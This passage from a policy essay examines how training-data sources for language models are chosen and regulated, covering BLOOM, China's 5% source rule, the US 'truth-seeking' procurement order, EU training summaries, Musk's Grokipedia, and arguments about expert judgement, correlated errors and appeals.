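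Speakers of a language could object before training began, and others could inspect the corpus later with a public search tool. But people had to take part in the project to influence what the corpus contained. The project could add a language if at least three fluent participants promised to choose its sources and guide its processing. The finished corpus covers 46 human languages but not German, Japanese or Russian.

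The work was also slow for the amount of text it produced. BLOOM trained on 366 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the total for Qwen3. The participants defined high-quality text as text "written by humans for humans" and left judgements about content to whoever had picked the source. Their procedure addressed who should choose sources, but it didn't require those people to check whether a source was accurate.

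### China's 5% rule

China's government regulates sources most directly. A national standard in force since November 2025 (translated by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2026) requires developers to sample each source before collecting it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not train on that source. A source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset.

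"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 risks, including discrimination, breaches of copyright and invasions of privacy. The first group consists of violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism, harming the national image and spreading "false and harmful information". Falsehood is only a small part of the test, so even an accurate report of police abuse could count against a website if an assessor decided that it harmed the national image. Removing such sites would also increase the share of state media in the corpus, which makes a model's answers more favourable to the government.

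The standard sets no sample size for the 5% check, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose 8% of a website's pages break the rules. A developer who examines 50 pages has a 23% chance of finding two or fewer that break them, in which case the site passes. With 500 pages, the chance of passing falls below 1%. For the text as a whole, the standard requires a manual check of at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable.

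Developers must also make answers conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This requirement would have favoured views later shown to be wrong, such as Lord Kelvin's in 1900 and those in the ulcer textbooks of 1984. The public can complain to the company that runs a service, but the standard gives the owners of a rejected website no procedure for appeal.

The standard is only "recommended", according to the catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025). But it supports the registration of AI services that can shape public opinion, so their developers have good reason to follow it. Several of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped to draft it. CSET, an American research centre, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications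 for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, a companion standard requires developers to record where their data came from, including web addresses and dataset names. A developer would need those records to add source labels.

### The US order on "truth-seeking" models

The US government sets conditions for the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires them to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking means giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admitting uncertainty. That December the White House budget office (OMB) published *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which explains how to apply the order.

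Federal agencies must write both principles into every new contract for a language model, except contracts for national security systems, where OMB only encourages it. A supplier has to provide its usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency may also ask what the developer did in pretraining that affects factual accuracy, or whether the developer changed the model to satisfy another government. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

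These rules still apply in late 2026. A letter from the Department of Energy (2026) to its purchasing staff repeats that they cover all new orders, and OMB's guidance runs until December 2027 unless the office extends it. The rules neither ban nor require any source. But the guidance gives no test for whether a disputed answer is true, so the agency must decide. The executive order also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, so the government takes a side in some of the disputes where it demands neutrality.

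A proposal from the FTC (2026) would reach beyond government purchases by treating a company as possibly deceiving consumers if it distorts a model's answers for undisclosed ideological aims. The agency took comments until 31 July 2026, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) shows no final version. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, adds that the proposal doesn't identify any consumer who was deceived. If the FTC adopts the proposal, a developer who gave some newspapers less weight without disclosing it might have to defend that choice. Publishing the source weights would at least let the developer answer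 that it had hidden nothing.

### The EU's public summaries

Under its AI Act, the European Union requires developers to publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training content, using an official template, but it doesn't tell them which sources to trust. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, developers must identify large datasets and list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000.

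The template's main purpose is to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright. It has no questions about accuracy or about why developers chose the websites they name. A developer who scraped 10 million domains would list a million. The owner of a site missing from the list couldn't tell whether the developer had rejected it or found too little text there.

Compliance was poor at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports finding five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The duty to publish them already applied to new models, but regulators could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, as the business federation FEDIL explains. A separate amendment that year delayed the rules on high-risk systems but not this duty. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

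| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Developers of general-purpose models |
| Rule about sources | Reject any with over 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content | None, though agencies may ask about pretraining | Publish a summary, including the main websites |
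| Standard of truth | Scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception" | Historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | None |
| Who can object | The public, to the company | Agency staff, to their agency and the supplier | Rightsholders, with the summary as evidence |
| Force in late 2026 | Recommended, but used in registration | Loss of the contract | Investigation and penalties |

### Elon Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

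Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has proposed replacing the sources altogether. In June 2025 he complained that xAI's model, Grok, was "parroting legacy media" in an answer about political violence. A few days later he announced that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He argued that models learn too much garbage from uncorrected text.

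Musk is right that training text contains many errors, and developers already use models to rewrite web pages in a clearer style. But under his plan, one model's output would also determine which claims stay in the corpus. Suppose 10% of the statements in a corpus are false, and the model corrects 80% of those but makes 3% of the true statements false. The false share falls to 4.7%, but the model introduced more than half of the remaining errors. Errors from a single source also tend to agree with one another, which makes them harder for a model to distinguish from the truth. Rewriting would also remove evidence of who originally said what.

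In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared it with Wikipedia and found that much of it closely followed Wikipedia's text. The differences were larger in articles on politicians and controversial subjects. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to Infowars, a conspiracy site, and Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. Using Wikipedia's own ratings to judge its rival is somewhat circular, but ratings by outside researchers gave a similar result. Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, and Grok decides whether to accept them.

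### Refusing to judge

A developer might prefer to stay out of these disputes and leave the reliability of sources alone. There is a simple argument that this is impossible:

1. No developer can train on everything that people have written.
2. Any rule for choosing documents gives some sources more weight than others.
3. Those weights affect which claims a model repeats.
4. A developer who refuses to judge reliability therefore still influences which claims the model repeats.

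The first premise would hold even for a developer with enough computing power to use a whole crawl, because a crawler visits only part of the web. The second premise also applies to random sampling, which favours whoever publishes most. In such a sample, the Pravda network's articles would easily outnumber those of the fact-checkers who refute them. The experiments on medical misinformation and state media support the third premise.

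The conclusion is sound, but it doesn't follow that deliberate judgement works better. A rule about page length also has side effects, but nobody writes one to help a political party, and a party could gain more by controlling a list of trusted newspapers. Impersonal rules can still do harm that nobody intended or noticed, as when GPT-3's filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from richer areas. Since no corpus is neutral, a developer should compare a proposed judge with the rule already in use.

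### How laypeople can identify experts

Experts seem best placed to judge which sources to trust, but the developer has to decide who the experts are and is a layperson on most subjects. Experts are right more often than other people about their own subjects, and laypeople cannot check most of their claims. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others.

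The American philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagines a novice listening to two people who both claim to be experts and who disagree. The novice has five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments they give, and how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree with them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their qualifications
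- their interests and biases
- their past record

A novice can't assess a technical argument directly, but may notice that one side always has an answer and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence of expertise. In writing, this evidence is weak, because a front group can hire people who argue well. Agreement among sources makes a claim more credible only if the others would have noticed a mistake. Followers who believe whatever a guru says add no evidence, however many there are, and neither do copies of a report. Qualifications help if the novice has reason to trust whoever awarded them. If a source's interests are known, the novice may also be able to tell that it is lobbying for restaurants.

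Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. He argues that novices can check some of that record, because a claim that only experts can judge when it is made can become easy for anyone to verify later. In his example, only someone who knows astronomy can work out today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a layperson in 1984 could not have settled whether a bacterium caused ulcers, but could later see whether antibiotics cured them.

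Experts therefore deserve more trust on some subjects than on others. They have a strong claim to it in astronomy and much of medicine, where outsiders can see whether predictions succeed. Their claim is weaker on the long-term effects of a minimum wage, because outsiders never observe what would have happened without one. On such subjects, a developer has less reason to let one group of experts exclude another, and more reason to keep text from both sides with their names attached.

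### One error in every model

Any judge of sources will make mistakes. If every developer relies on the same judge, every model will inherit the same mistakes, and users won't be able to detect them by comparing models.

Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular accurate source. If five developers share that judge's list, there is a 5% chance that all five models lack the source. If each developer judges independently with the same error rate, an average of 5% of the models still lack it, but the chance that all five do is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million, and the chance that a majority do is about 1 in 860. Independent judgement makes errors easier to discover, because some model will usually disagree, but it doesn't make the average model any better.

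Defenders of a shared list can reply that it is easier to correct, since one successful complaint fixes it for everybody, and that five small teams may each judge sources worse than one large team. Separate developers are also less independent than they seem, because most start from the same crawl and many could end up buying the same ratings. Their models can also use one another's material. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that ChatGPT was citing Grokipedia in some answers, so one company's choice of sources had already affected what another company's users were told.

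### Judges with something to gain

Whoever judges sources can make honest mistakes, but they can also deliberately promote their own side by making some claims common in a model's answers and others rare. Governments and company owners benefit when the public believes certain claims, and users are unlikely to notice abuse because they can't see what a corpus leaves out. It seems to follow that no government or interested party should judge sources.

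China's rule on the "national image" shows that the danger is real. Its draft companion standard treated criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem, according to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. Musk's complaint about Grok shows that a private owner can also have strong feelings about a particular answer.

But the second premise would disqualify every judge with an interest in the result, which would leave nobody to choose a corpus. Developers want to please customers and regulators, rating companies need subscribers, and Wikipedia's editors have political opinions. Governments differ from these judges because they can punish people who publish a different list. A publisher can respond to a bad NewsGuard rating by starting its own rating service, but a Chinese website that fails the 5% rule can't respond to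 the regulator that way.

The third premise is a better one to address, because developers don't have to keep their omissions secret. A government can, as the EU does, require developers to disclose their sources without ruling on what is true. But disclosure can become a form of pressure when officials single out one organisation. The FTC's action against NewsGuard began as a demand for records, whereas the EU asks every developer to complete the same form.

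### Published criteria and appeals

Chua finds lists of approved and banned sites hard to maintain as AI helps people create more sites. The lists also favour established names over newcomers. She asks who could pick the most authoritative source in Kathmandu, and how anyone else would know that the choice was right. She proposes writing down the steps a determined fact-checker follows and having software apply them to each site. The software would look up when the site began, who works there, how it handles corrections, who links to it and what others have written about it. It would record each step so that a critic could point to the one that went wrong.

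This is lateral reading with published instructions. Its weakness, as Chua acknowledges, is that propagandists can also read the criteria and learn what to imitate. A front group can write a corrections policy in an afternoon but can't easily arrange years of independent coverage, so outside evidence should count for more. However, outside evidence can't show that an honest blog is trustworthy if nobody has written about it.

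Appeals would let the blog's owner supply what the software missed. The developer would have to hear them before training, because it can't easily add a source to a finished model. It could publish its decision about each site and wait for objections. If the owners of 1% of the 40.2 million hosts in the August 2026 crawl appealed and each case took ten minutes, the reviews would take one person about 33 years of full-time work. A large company could afford that, though ten minutes wouldn't settle a dispute like the one over the ADL. Who hears the appeal also matters. Grokipedia's readers and the ADL's supporters both had to appeal to whoever had made the original decision.

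### Competing corpora and judgement by subject

Several competing corpora would limit the damage from any one judge, provided that different judges chose the sources for each. Open collections such as the Common Pile already let developers start from someone else's choices and change them. However, each political camp might train a model on the sources it likes, and many users might then choose the model that agreed with them. Published source lists would at least let users see why two models disagreed.

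Judging each outlet by subject reduces the harm done by each decision, whoever makes it. Suppose an outlet publishes 900 articles on sport, of which 98% are accurate, and 100 on health, of which 50% are. Overall, 6.8% of its articles are inaccurate. A rule like China's 5% limit, applied to inaccuracy, would reject the whole outlet and lose 882 accurate articles on sport. A 10% limit would admit all 50 inaccurate articles on health. Dropping only the health articles would keep the sport articles, of which 2% are inaccurate.

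Wikipedia's editors also judged the ADL separately by subject. They had to decide where one subject ended and another began, because statements about antisemitism are often also statements about Israel. Judging by subject also takes more decisions. Rating NewsGuard's 35,000 sources on the 24 topics in the Olmo 3 pipeline would require up to 840,000 ratings. Software could propose most of them, leaving people to review the subjects where mistakes do the most harm, such as medicine, and those where the judges have a stake.
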